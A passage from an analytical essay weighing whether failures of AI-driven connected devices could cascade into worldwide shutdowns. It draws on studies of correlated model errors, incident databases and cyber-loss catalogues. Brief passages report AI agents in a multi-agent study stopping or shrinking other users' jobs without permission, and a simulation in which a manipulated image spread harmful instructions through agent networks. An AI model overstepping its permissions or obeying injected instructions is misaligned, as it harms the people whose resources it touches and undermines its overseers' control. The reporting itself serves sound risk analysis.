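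Research is also thin. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. Of these, 157 dealt with new abilities for attackers or defenders, and only 23 with failures that spread from one system to another. The paper calls the evidence on such failures sparse, and warns that its counts show what people have written about, not how often incidents happen. Its main example is a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant gives a grid operator bad advice, which strains neighbouring systems. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments on AI models, and applying it to devices requires inference.

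### The same mistake in many machines

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People usually worry that these decision-makers will all fail together when conditions change unexpectedly, but Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

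In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, one firm after the other. If both use the same ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on it, even if the ranking is mistaken. If the firms rank candidates separately, the second firm benefits from an independent assessment. A shared algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if both relied on less accurate human judgement.

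This harm arises only when devices compete for the same thing. Robotaxis might suffer it if they all chose the same detour or charging station, but refrigerators don't compete with one another. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves other models of monoculture for future work.

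The ordinary worry about unexpected conditions is more relevant to a claim about shutdowns. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that interpret images. Each model had to follow a path through a picture and list the colours along it. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave exactly the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, although a huge number of wrong answers were possible. Running a model a second time is therefore a poor check on its first answer, and cars with copies of one model will probably misread the same scene in the same way.

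Buying models from different companies reduces the risk less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Future models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

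Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both give the right answer would then both be marked wrong. Such errors would also make accurate models look more alike than they are. They probably don't explain the whole effect, because Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 20 models' ratings of job applications with human ratings.

### What correlation does to a backup

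A carmaker might install two different models so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often this fails. If the models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both err together with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model misses one pedestrian in a thousand. The formula gives these results:

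| Correlation between errors | Both models miss the same pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.26 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 0.36 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 0.60 | 1 in 1,700 |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models that judged whether statements were true. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But mixing families barely reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

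These models made many mistakes, so they would often have been wrong together even if their errors had been uncorrelated. When mistakes are rare, as they must be in a car, correlation accounts for nearly all joint failures. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then prevent more than a quarter of those failures, but the two models would still fail together about 260 times as often as two independent models. This assumes that rare errors are as strongly correlated as common ones, which nobody seems to have measured.

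### Do cameras and controllers behave like language models?

A car has to recognise objects and control its movement, which is quite different from answering questions. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with separate data and different designs, but the classifiers' errors still had a correlation of about 0.60. Giving each network data from a different simulated sensor lowered the correlation more. Special training could reduce it to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. The team used small academic image sets, such as handwritten characters, so the exact figure may not apply to roads.

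*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) came closer to real driving by testing seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One detector, YOLOv8n, got an average of 19% of objects wrong. YOLOv8n and a newer version from the same family were wrong together about 15% of the time, while YOLOv8n and FCOS, which has a different design, were wrong together 8% of the time. Five different detectors sharing one camera were all wrong about 4% of the time, compared with 10% for a single detector with five cameras mounted close together.

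Those figures somewhat exaggerate the benefit of variety. If one detector reports an object that isn't there, the false alarm is added to the total and counts as corrected unless another detector repeats it. A detector that produces many unusual false alarms can therefore improve the score without finding more pedestrians. The images also came from a single simulated town.

Models sometimes fail together because of the scene rather than anything the models share. *HiBug2* (2025) sorted images into groups and identified the groups on which each model did worst. For four object detectors of different designs, the worst tenth of groups overlapped by 86% on average. The paper suggests that the task itself is probably the cause, since some objects are hard for any detector to locate. The overlap was only 31% for three models that classified whole images. Adding a second supplier's model may therefore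 offer little protection in the hardest scenes.

Different perception models thus seem to share errors, though how much they share varies a lot with the task. None of these experiments tested learned controllers, the programs that choose a car's steering or a battery's output.

Even when device failures are strongly correlated, they don't necessarily happen at the same moment. A bad update can stop cars in Phoenix and London on the same day, regardless of what is on the road. But if a model can't recognise flooded roads, that flaw affects its cars only where there is a flood. A shared blind spot is therefore more likely to cause a citywide stoppage, or a series of separate accidents, than a worldwide shutdown. The exception would be an input that reaches devices everywhere at once, such as a date or a faulty satellite signal.

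*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes between the risk from one widely used model and the risk of several models failing together. Its examples include biased hiring and volatile markets. Biased decisions can add up to a large harm over months, so timing matters much less for them than for a shutdown.

### Controllers that react to one another

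Devices can also fail together without any shared defect if each one responds to what the others do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as an example. The market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automatic trading programs reacted to falling prices and to one another. Later studies concluded that these programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

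Car chargers that respond to the price of electricity could produce a similar effect. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts (MW) too high, so the price rises and chargers cut their use. If they cut 150 MW, demand is 50 MW too low. The price falls, the chargers respond again, and demand becomes 25 MW too high. The swings soon fade. Now suppose there are 50% more chargers with the same settings. They cut 225 MW, which leaves demand 125 MW too low, then 156 MW too high, then 195 MW too low. The swings grow and the grid becomes unstable, although only the number of chargers has changed.

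Chargers with simple fixed rules could also all charge at the same hour, just as German solar inverters could have disconnected together at 50.2 hertz. Learning could make the problem better or worse. A controller might learn that a cheap hour becomes expensive when everyone uses it, and spread its charging over the night. But if many controllers learn from the same price history, they might all settle on the same hour. A regulator could find the German problem by reading the inverters' rule, but these controllers would have no written rule that sets the hour.

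Evidence from real grids is missing. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a hypothetical scenario to identify possible risks, in which AI trading agents imitate one another and destabilise an electricity market. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied such dynamics in small, abstract games.

In their own driving experiment, they trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which in their setup told drivers to make way for emergency vehicles on opposite sides. When responding to the same street scenes, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Two systems can therefore block a road even though each follows its own rules correctly. But the experiment deliberately used contradictory rules, and a manufacturer would normally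 use the rules of the country where the car drives.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides much more data, although only for software. The study ran 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a single AI agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each person.

The teams did worse in all four settings tested. When agents shared a computing budget, a single agent based on the model Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that couldn't. Larger teams often became passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on some other models repeatedly stopped or shrank other users' jobs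 without permission.

Better instructions solved much of the problem. In the simulated clinic, clear rules about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. The agents were language models handling appointments and budgets, while most device controllers are much narrower programs. The nearest physical equivalent might be robotaxis from rival companies at a blocked junction, where every car waits for another to move. That could cause a traffic jam, but the experiments give no reason to expect it to spread beyond the junction.

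### Is a learned system harder to repair?

Gangu argued that engineers would struggle to trace a large failure, partly because it can be unclear what rules an AI system is following. This is true to some extent. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the 2024 crash to one specific error, but a learned model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and an error usually can't be traced to any single one.

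Engineers can still look for patterns in the errors. *HiBug2* does this by grouping the images a model handles badly, and it found between 2,014 and 4,808 groups for each of the four object detectors it tested. Engineers then have to decide which groups matter, collect more examples and retrain the model. Retraining can change how the model handles situations it used to get right, so they have to test those again.

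A company can think it has fixed a fault in a driving system when it hasn't. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. At least five happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. Public accounts don't show whether the fault was in a learned model or in a rule that an engineer had written.

Proving that a repair works can take a lot of driving. Gottschalk and colleagues use a standard statistical rule: if a fleet drives N kilometres without a fault, we can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 3/N per kilometre. Showing that a fault now occurs less than once per million kilometres therefore takes 3 million fault-free kilometres. Baidu's Apollo Go fleet, which drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, could cover that distance in about eight days. Gottschalk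 and colleagues also estimate that human drivers in Germany cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To show that its cars are safer than that, the same fleet would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident, which would take more than five years. Simulations can shorten the process, but only to the extent that they resemble real roads.

Operators can sometimes restore service without understanding a fault. If a new model behaves badly, they can reinstall the previous one, as they would with ordinary software. That wouldn't help with a blind spot that earlier models shared and that became visible only in an unusual flood.

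Gangu's other reason, that the devices have many points of connection, has little to do with AI. The Amazon outage lasted over fourteen hours because one failure in ordinary software led to others, even though the company's engineers knew the system well. A learned model makes it harder to explain a failure and to prove that the failure won't happen again, but there is little evidence that learned models make outages longer.

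### Finding and exploiting flaws

AI can help attackers break into devices that contain no AI. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic initially released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear.

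Even if AI only makes known flaws easier to exploit, it adds to the risk from connected devices, because many of them go unpatched for years. In December 2020 the security company Armis reported that 97% of the industrial devices affected by its VxWorks flaws were still unpatched, 17 months after it had announced the flaws. Armis had a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection for such devices, but other cases fit the pattern. For example, a variant of WannaCry stopped machines at the chipmaker TSMC 17 months after Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it exploited.

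Restricting a powerful model gives defenders some time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates that the best downloadable models trail the leading ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own computers, so its developer can't cut off a criminal who misuses it.

Half a year is long enough to fix some devices but much too short for others. If owners install a fix on half of the remaining unprotected devices every month, about 1% still lack it after six and a half months, when attackers can download a model able to exploit the flaw. If the same halving takes a year, 69% still lack it at that point.

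Many attackers don't need AI's help, since factory passwords were enough for Mirai and for much of the attack on Polish wind and solar farms. AI may be more useful for attacking unusual devices. Attackers once had to develop a separate method for each make, and rare makes were often not worth the effort. If AI makes these methods easy to develop, a varied mix of devices offers less protection than it used to.

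Thapa and colleagues point out that anyone attacking industrial equipment still needs to understand the physical process and the particular site. They found stronger evidence for AI that assists human attackers than for AI that breaks into infrastructure on its own. However, their search for sources ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

AI agents could also allow a new kind of contagion. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents as they exchanged messages. If the number of affected agents doubled every round, it would reach a million in about 20 rounds. The instructions travel in ordinary messages, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. But most meters, inverters and industrial robots don't exchange images or written instructions with one another,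 so the danger is greater for devices that a general AI assistant controls.

### Fixing flaws first

The same abilities help people who maintain devices. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was meant to let organisations secure their software before attackers had similar tools. Manufacturers also have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code, can search it for flaws before they sell a product, and are normally the only ones who can sign an update that the device will accept.

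Automatic repair of software flaws already worked fairly well in 2025. In August, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than a few days of an expert's time. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

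AI could also remove whole classes of flaws. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year came from mistakes in handling memory, the same general kind of mistake that crashed computers running CrowdStrike's software. Newer programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, but rewriting old firmware by hand is slow and expensive. AI coding tools make rewriting it much cheaper. Manufacturers could also use them to rebuild old products with 64-bit clocks before 2038.

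Defenders can also use AI to sort alerts and investigate unusual behaviour, as Thapa and colleagues note, but they have to meet stricter standards than attackers. An attacker can try many methods and ignore the ones that fail, whereas a power company can't let an AI system disconnect healthy equipment every time it raises a false alarm. The company may also need human approval and a record of each decision, which slows its response.

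The main obstacle is getting repairs onto devices. Suppose a company takes two months to find and fix a flaw, and its customers take another 17 months to install the fix. If AI reduced the company's part to one day, the total would fall only from 19 months to about 17. Until customers install a published fix, it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may be nobody left to sign an update.

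AI will therefore probably help defenders most where devices update automatically, and attackers most where devices are old or abandoned. But automatic updates are also risky. If companies respond to faster attacks by sending AI-written fixes to every device within hours, they will have little time to catch errors like the one in CrowdStrike's 2024 update.

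## How often do failures cascade, and how much have they cost?

The best evidence on how often failures spread comes from records of many incidents. Accounts of single incidents can't show this, because people write mostly about failures that did spread. The records suggest that failures in one service often reach another but rarely go much further, and that cyber incidents have cost far less than natural disasters. They are weakest on rare, very large events, which matter most to a claim about global shutdowns.

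### Failures that spread from one service to another

*Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) used a database of news reports on more than 2,375 serious failures in electricity, telecommunications, transport and other basic services worldwide. The European sample had 1,749 incidents in 29 countries, according to *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems* (Ouyang, 2014).

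The team sorted the incidents by whether they caused another failure, resulted from one, or did neither. About 15% caused at least one other failure. More than half of these were in energy and about a quarter in telecommunications.

Most cascades were short. Of about 500 failures that resulted from another, 421 were one step from the original failure, 76 were two steps away and only 4 were three steps away. On average, an original failure caused about 0.34 others, a failure one step away caused about 0.18, and a failure two steps away caused about 0.05. In the branching model, a cascade can keep growing only if this average is above 1.

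*Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) describes how a broken water pipe flooded a major telecommunications site in Rome in 2004. The main power supply failed, water kept the backup generators from starting, and the batteries were damaged. Fiumicino airport had to close its check-in desks, banks and post offices had delays, and the local electricity company could no longer monitor or control its grid remotely. All of these services depended directly on the flooded site, so the failure affected many services but spread only one step from the site.

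If the electricity company had then cut power to other telecommunications sites, the damage would have spread in both directions, as in Buldyrev's model of coupled networks. The European sample contained only two cases of such interdependence. Ouyang suggests there may be so few because operators manage these links well, the links are weak, or the failures are too technical for journalists to notice.

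The database had grown to more than 4,500 events by June 2009, and *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) again found that few sectors started cascades. *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) concluded that cascades are not rare, but mostly follow a few one-way paths from energy and telecommunications and stop quickly.

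Van Eeten and colleagues argued that this weakens the case for more intrusive government oversight. That doesn't quite follow, because existing rules on backup power may be one reason the cascades were short. The data are also old, since in 2009 few household devices needed a cloud service and there were no robotaxis. *Cascading Failure Propagation and Perfect Storms in Interdependent Infrastructures* argues that small disruptions seem increasingly likely to grow, because extreme weather, disrepair, cyberattacks and new technology all strain infrastructure.

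### What journalists notice

News reports probably exaggerate how often failures spread. Suppose 1,000 failures happen and 50 of them spread to another service. If journalists report 80% of the failures that spread and 10% of the rest, their reports will cover 40 that spread and 95 that didn't. Almost 30% of the reported failures will have spread, about six times the true share of 5%.

The same reports probably make cascades look shorter than they are. A journalist can easily see that a power cut stopped the trains, but may not learn that a hospital ran short of supplies because a delivery was on one of them. If reports include each further step 70% of the time, only 17% of five-step cascades will appear in full. The fall from 0.34 to 0.05 in the European sample may therefore be partly due to incomplete reporting.

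Official records avoid some of these problems. Telecommunications companies in the European Union must report incidents above certain thresholds. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, measures these incidents in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the number of hours. This makes incidents easy to add up, but an hour without service for a million people counts the same as 1,000 hours for 1,000 people, even though the longer outage could do much more harm to each person. The data also cover only one sector, so they are less useful for tracing a failure into hospitals or banks.

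Databases of cyber incidents are larger but rely heavily on public reports. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* contains 13,327 events from 2014 to 2023. Since January 2025, its staff have used a broader search that finds more reports in languages other than English, so a later rise in the count could partly reflect better searching. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) found in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* that reported events became much more frequent between 2008 and 2016, but that rise could also partly reflect better searching.

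### Blackouts have no typical size

Power grids have some of the longest records of cascading failures. The electrical engineer Ian Dobson and colleagues studied North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that their sizes had a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning very large blackouts are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Some blackouts are thousands of times as large as others.

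The sizes of the blackouts roughly followed a power law. In a simple case, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare, so out of 1,000 blackouts that each affect at least 1,000 homes, about 100 would affect at least 10,000, ten at least 100,000, and one at least a million.

Dobson and colleagues inferred that grids operate near a critical point, where each failure causes about one more on average. They proposed that grids keep returning to that point because growing demand gradually uses up spare capacity and large blackouts lead companies to add more. If they are right, preventing small blackouts can make large ones more likely, because companies may respond by running their lines closer to the limit.

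However, blackout sizes could have a heavy tail even if the grid isn't near a critical point, because storms and cities also vary enormously in size. If a single failure tends to cut off a whole city, the sizes of blackouts will reflect the sizes of cities, even if no failure causes another.

The American record also has gaps. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL, 2013) notes that the number of reported events jumped when the government changed its reporting rules. In the 1990s, for example, the number of companies required to report rose from around 50 to around 200. Officials also don't know how many events go unreported. These problems make trends over time unreliable, but they probably affect the count of large blackouts less, since those are hard to miss.

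When failure sizes have a heavy tail, a short record is a poor guide to the largest failure. Suppose ten failures a year each affect at least 1,000 homes, and the chance that any one of them affects at least *x* thousand homes is 1/*x*. Over ten years, the chance that all 100 failures affect fewer than *x* thousand homes is (1 − 1/*x*)¹⁰⁰, which equals one half when *x* is about 145. The largest failure in a typical decade therefore affects about 145,000 homes. The same calculation for a century, with 1,000 failures, gives about 1.4 million homes.

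The worst failure in a century would typically be ten times as large as the worst an engineer would see in ten years of perfect data. If failure sizes had a thinner, exponential tail, it would typically be only about one and a half times as large.

Blackout sizes can't follow a power law indefinitely, because a blackout can't affect more homes than the grid serves. Common-cause failures of connected devices are also limited, by the number of devices that share the same software, so an inventory of shared software could be a better guide to the worst case than another ten years of incident records.

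### The cost of past cyber catastrophes

Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, has tried to list every cyber catastrophe and its cost. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 from 1998 to 2024 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion. An earlier version of the list, in War on the Rocks, had 21 events and a total of $310.4 billion.

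These totals are much less certain than they look. Johansmeyer chose among 93 estimates from 20 sources, including popular lists of the "worst viruses" with no stated method. For the 1998 Chernobyl virus, the only source had a range from $250 million to "several billion". Johansmeyer chose $1 billion and admits it would be fair to call this "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

Two pieces of malicious software, SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), account for about 41% of the total. For both, Johansmeyer relied largely on estimates from the security firm Mi2g, which critics accused of exaggerating cyber risks. If the critics were right, past losses were even smaller than the catalogue's figures. That would also weaken one of Johansmeyer's main findings, that cyber catastrophes have become much less costly, because 82% of the losses in the catalogue came before 2005. The seven events since 2009 cost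 only about $24 billion.

The number of events may be rising again. *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* (Johansmeyer, 2024) lists four in 16 months, although together they cost only $5.7 billion. Some recent figures may be too low. The catalogue gives $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, but its owner, UnitedHealth, later reported a cost of about $3.1 billion for that year.

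Governments caused about a ninth of the recorded losses. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* gives the amount in its title as $40 billion over 26 years. This matches the catalogue's combined losses for WannaCry, NotPetya and Yaha, a virus from a conflict between India and Pakistan. Yaha accounts for more than half of that sum, and its loss figure comes from a single estimate.

Estimates for the two best-known recent events also vary widely. The White House estimated that NotPetya, which spread from Ukrainian accounting software, cost $10 billion, or about $13 billion in 2025 dollars. RAND researchers modelled the effects on other businesses and estimated $3 billion to $57 billion, a range Johansmeyer excluded as too wide to be useful. The insurance data service PCS put insured losses at more than $3 billion.

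Johansmeyer used an estimate from the analytics firm Cyence that the faulty CrowdStrike update cost $1.7 billion. A competitor, Parametrix, estimated $5.4 billion, even though it counted only large American companies. Johansmeyer preferred the lower figure because it was more consistent with insurers' estimates of their own losses. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, because Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the cost.

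The catalogue is also an imperfect guide to failures of connected devices. Most of its events disrupted office computers and email. It excludes attacks with a single victim, so it would probably leave out one like the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, even though suppliers also had losses. It omits blackouts such as the one in Spain and Portugal. Nobody seems to have compiled a similar catalogue for device failures.

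### Losses in imagined disasters

Insurers can't rely on past losses alone, because they need to know whether they could survive something worse. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments company disrupts businesses around the world. The modelled cost to the global economy is $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average of three versions that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Insurance would cover only part of these losses.

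An earlier Lloyd's scenario, from 2015, is more relevant to connected devices. In it, malicious software damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. The modelled cost is between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, of which insurers would pay $21 billion to $71 billion.

| Event or scenario | Loss | How the figure was made | Insured or total |
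|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1.7 billion or $5.4 billion | Modelled after a real event | Total, but the higher figure covers only large US companies |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Government estimate after a real event | Total |
| 24 cyber catastrophes, 1998–2024 | $356 billion in 2025 dollars | Johansmeyer's selection of published estimates | Total |
| Natural disasters, 2024 | $320 billion | Estimated from damage in real events | Total |
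| US blackout scenario | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Modelled, hypothetical | Total |
| Payments attack scenario | $3.5 trillion over five years | Modelled, hypothetical | Total |

All of these figures are estimates, because even for real events nobody added up every victim's losses. The figures for scenarios have an additional source of error, since the events they describe may not be possible.

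Johansmeyer doubts the Lloyd's figures because the modellers had so little data on extreme events that they had to extrapolate a long way. The $3.5 trillion scenario would cost about 48 times as much as SoBig, the costliest event in the catalogue.

Whether that gap makes the scenario implausible depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If the next 24 catastrophes come from the same distribution as the last 24, the chance that they include a new record is one half, whatever the distribution. If a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, the chance that the largest of them is at least *r* times the old record is about 1/(1 + *r*), or 2% for *r* = 48. If a loss a hundred times as large is only ten times as rare, the chance is about 13%. We can't tell from 24 rough estimates which of these is closer to the truth, and the next 24 events may not resemble the last, since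 many more machines now depend on networks.

### Do device losses exceed those from natural disasters?

In February 2018 Gangu predicted that the risks from intelligent, connected devices would soon exceed those of natural disasters. Almost nine years later, recorded losses are still far lower. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024, according to the insurer Munich Re. The three cyber catastrophes in Johansmeyer's catalogue for that year, including CrowdStrike, cost a total of $4.3 billion, about 1.3% as much. Even in 2003, the worst year in the catalogue, cyber catastrophes cost about $132 billion.

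Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) gives a much higher figure for natural disaster losses in 2024, $635.8 billion. Estimates differ in which events and indirect costs they include, but the choice of estimate doesn't change the result of this test. Using the higher figure, natural disasters in 2024 alone cost more than all 24 cyber catastrophes combined.

The comparison is imperfect because the catalogue leaves out smaller incidents, whose losses could add up to a lot. But most of the losses it includes came from ordinary computers, so losses from connected devices alone were probably much lower.

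Gangu could also reply that risk includes disasters that haven't happened yet. If a global device shutdown cost $3.5 trillion, as in the Lloyd's payments scenario, it would have to happen about once every 11 years, a chance of roughly 9% a year, to add $320 billion to average annual losses, which is what natural disasters cost in 2024. With a 1% chance each year, it would add $35 billion, about a ninth as much.

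No event of that size happened in the 27 years from 1998 to 2024. If the risk had been 9% every year, the chance of seeing none in that period would have been only about 8%. This is fairly strong evidence that the average risk was below 9% a year. It is much weaker evidence about the risk today, because there were far fewer connected devices in most of those years.

### How large is "systemic"?

Experts can agree on what happened in an incident and still disagree about whether it was systemic. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares several definitions. The American cybersecurity agency CISA focuses on threats to national functions such as the water supply. The European Systemic Risk Board focuses on incidents in finance that could damage the wider economy. Many insurers call a risk systemic if it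 could hit too many customers at once to be insurable.

Whether a cyber event counts as systemic depends on the definition. In 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline to the American East Coast. Forscey and colleagues think the US cybersecurity agency CISA might call this systemic, but it didn't destabilise financial markets and cost insurers little. Reports from the Swiss Re Institute in 2017 and the EastWest Institute in 2019 concluded that no cyber event had yet been systemic, while the analytics firm Cyberhedge called the SolarWinds break-in of 2020 systemic.

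Forscey and colleagues distinguish a chain reaction, in which a failure spreads from one service to others that depend on it, from what they call "contagion", in which identical copies of a component fail together or in quick succession. Their "contagion" includes common-cause failures, so a reader who takes the word literally could overestimate how many incidents spread like an infection.

They judge that the effects of past incidents were "ultimately contained", and that none came close to the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. One of their examples is the Facebook outage of October 2021. A mistaken command during maintenance disconnected the company's data centres, and its address servers then stopped sending the rest of the internet the information needed to reach it. Staff also struggled to get physical access to the equipment. Billions of people lost access to Facebook,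 Instagram and WhatsApp, but service returned after six hours.

Even so, Forscey and colleagues expect a national or global catastrophe eventually. They argue that many past incidents could have been much worse if an attacker had wanted to do more damage or a safeguard had failed. Allianz Commercial (2026), an insurer, similarly describes the CrowdStrike failure and the 2025 Amazon outage as near misses. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* starts from the WannaCry attack, which reached 150 countries, and proposes a way to estimate losses from more extreme events.

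Near misses are evidence of weaknesses, but they don't show how often a weakness leads to disaster. If safeguards stop 99 in 100 dangerous faults, we should expect a long list of near misses. The list would look much the same at first if they stopped 999 in 1,000, although the risk would be ten times lower. Like Gangu, insurers have a commercial interest in people worrying about large losses.

Johansmeyer's strongest argument for a limit on losses is that people can usually reverse digital damage. Companies can often restore data from a backup or send a correction to every computer at once. In War on the Rocks, he contrasts this with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of places needing physical repair, some of them hard to reach.

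This argument is weaker for connected devices than for office computers. Software disabled the American routers in 2023 and Samsung's refrigerators in 2026, but repairing them was more like repairing storm damage. The catalogue contains few such events, so its losses are a poor guide to the cost of a much larger one.

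## Could a shutdown be worldwide and last for months?

Most large failures so far have been either widespread or long, but not both. The faulty CrowdStrike update stopped computers around the world, but almost all of them were working again within ten days. Jaguar Land Rover built no cars for five weeks, while other carmakers carried on. A worldwide shutdown lasting months would need a cause common to several continents and damage that nobody can repair quickly.

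### What would continents have to share?

Separate failures are very unlikely to add up to a worldwide one by chance. Suppose each of three continents has a week-long blackout about once a century. If the blackouts are independent, each continent is dark for a fraction 0.01 × 7/365 ≈ 0.00019 of the time. All three are dark together only if one blackout begins while the other two are under way. The chance of that in any year is about

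3 × 0.01 × 0.00019² ≈ 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. A worldwide shutdown would therefore need a common cause, and many of the things that devices share don't reach everywhere.

| What devices share | Possible reach | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A software product or update server | Every country with customers | Competing products |
| A cloud or login service | Customers on every continent | Other providers, devices with local fallback |
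| A certificate or clock limit | Everywhere at the same second | Products with other certificates or 64-bit clocks |
| Satellite navigation and timing | Worldwide | Several satellite systems, local clocks, other sensors |
| A power grid | Part of a continent, or most of one | No synchronous link across oceans |
| A mobile network | Usually one country | Rival operators, although many buy the same equipment |

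The separation between power grids is probably the strongest barrier to a worldwide shutdown. No alternating-current line crosses an ocean, so a cascade can't carry a blackout from Europe to America, and North America alone has several grids that aren't synchronized with each other. A faulty update or an attacker would have to disrupt enough devices on every grid at the same moment. Time zones make this harder with solar inverters, because switching them off has no effect at night, and when it is noon in Spain it is 3 a.m. in California.

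IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that 74% of the industrial robots that factories installed in 2024 went to Asia, 16% to Europe and 9% to the Americas. A fault that stopped every new robot in Asia would be a disaster for manufacturing but not a worldwide shutdown. If the fault instead stopped every new robot in Europe and the Americas, it would affect a wider area but only a quarter of the machines.

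About a quarter of the world's people are offline, according to *When digital systems fail* (2026), an expert report published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) with the UN disaster agency and the French university Sciences Po. A cloud failure wouldn't directly affect much of what these people do, but it could still hurt them by delaying the ships and payments they rely on for fuel and medicine.

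A solar storm is the clearest example of a cause that can affect many companies and countries at once. Charged particles from the sun can disturb satellite signals and cause unwanted currents in long power lines. The ITU team's scenario is a repeat of the Carrington Event, the 1859 storm that set some telegraph offices on fire. Satellite navigation becomes unreliable worldwide within two hours, and driverless cars stop. Real cars might be less affected, since they also use cameras, lidar and stored maps to determine their location.

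Published estimates of the chance of such a storm in the next decade range from under 2% to about 12%, or roughly 0.2% to 1.3% a year. The storm could affect an enormous area, but satellite signals would mostly recover when it passed. A months-long shutdown would require lasting damage to equipment.

### From a restart to a new machine

The length of a shutdown depends on the kind of repair that the devices need.

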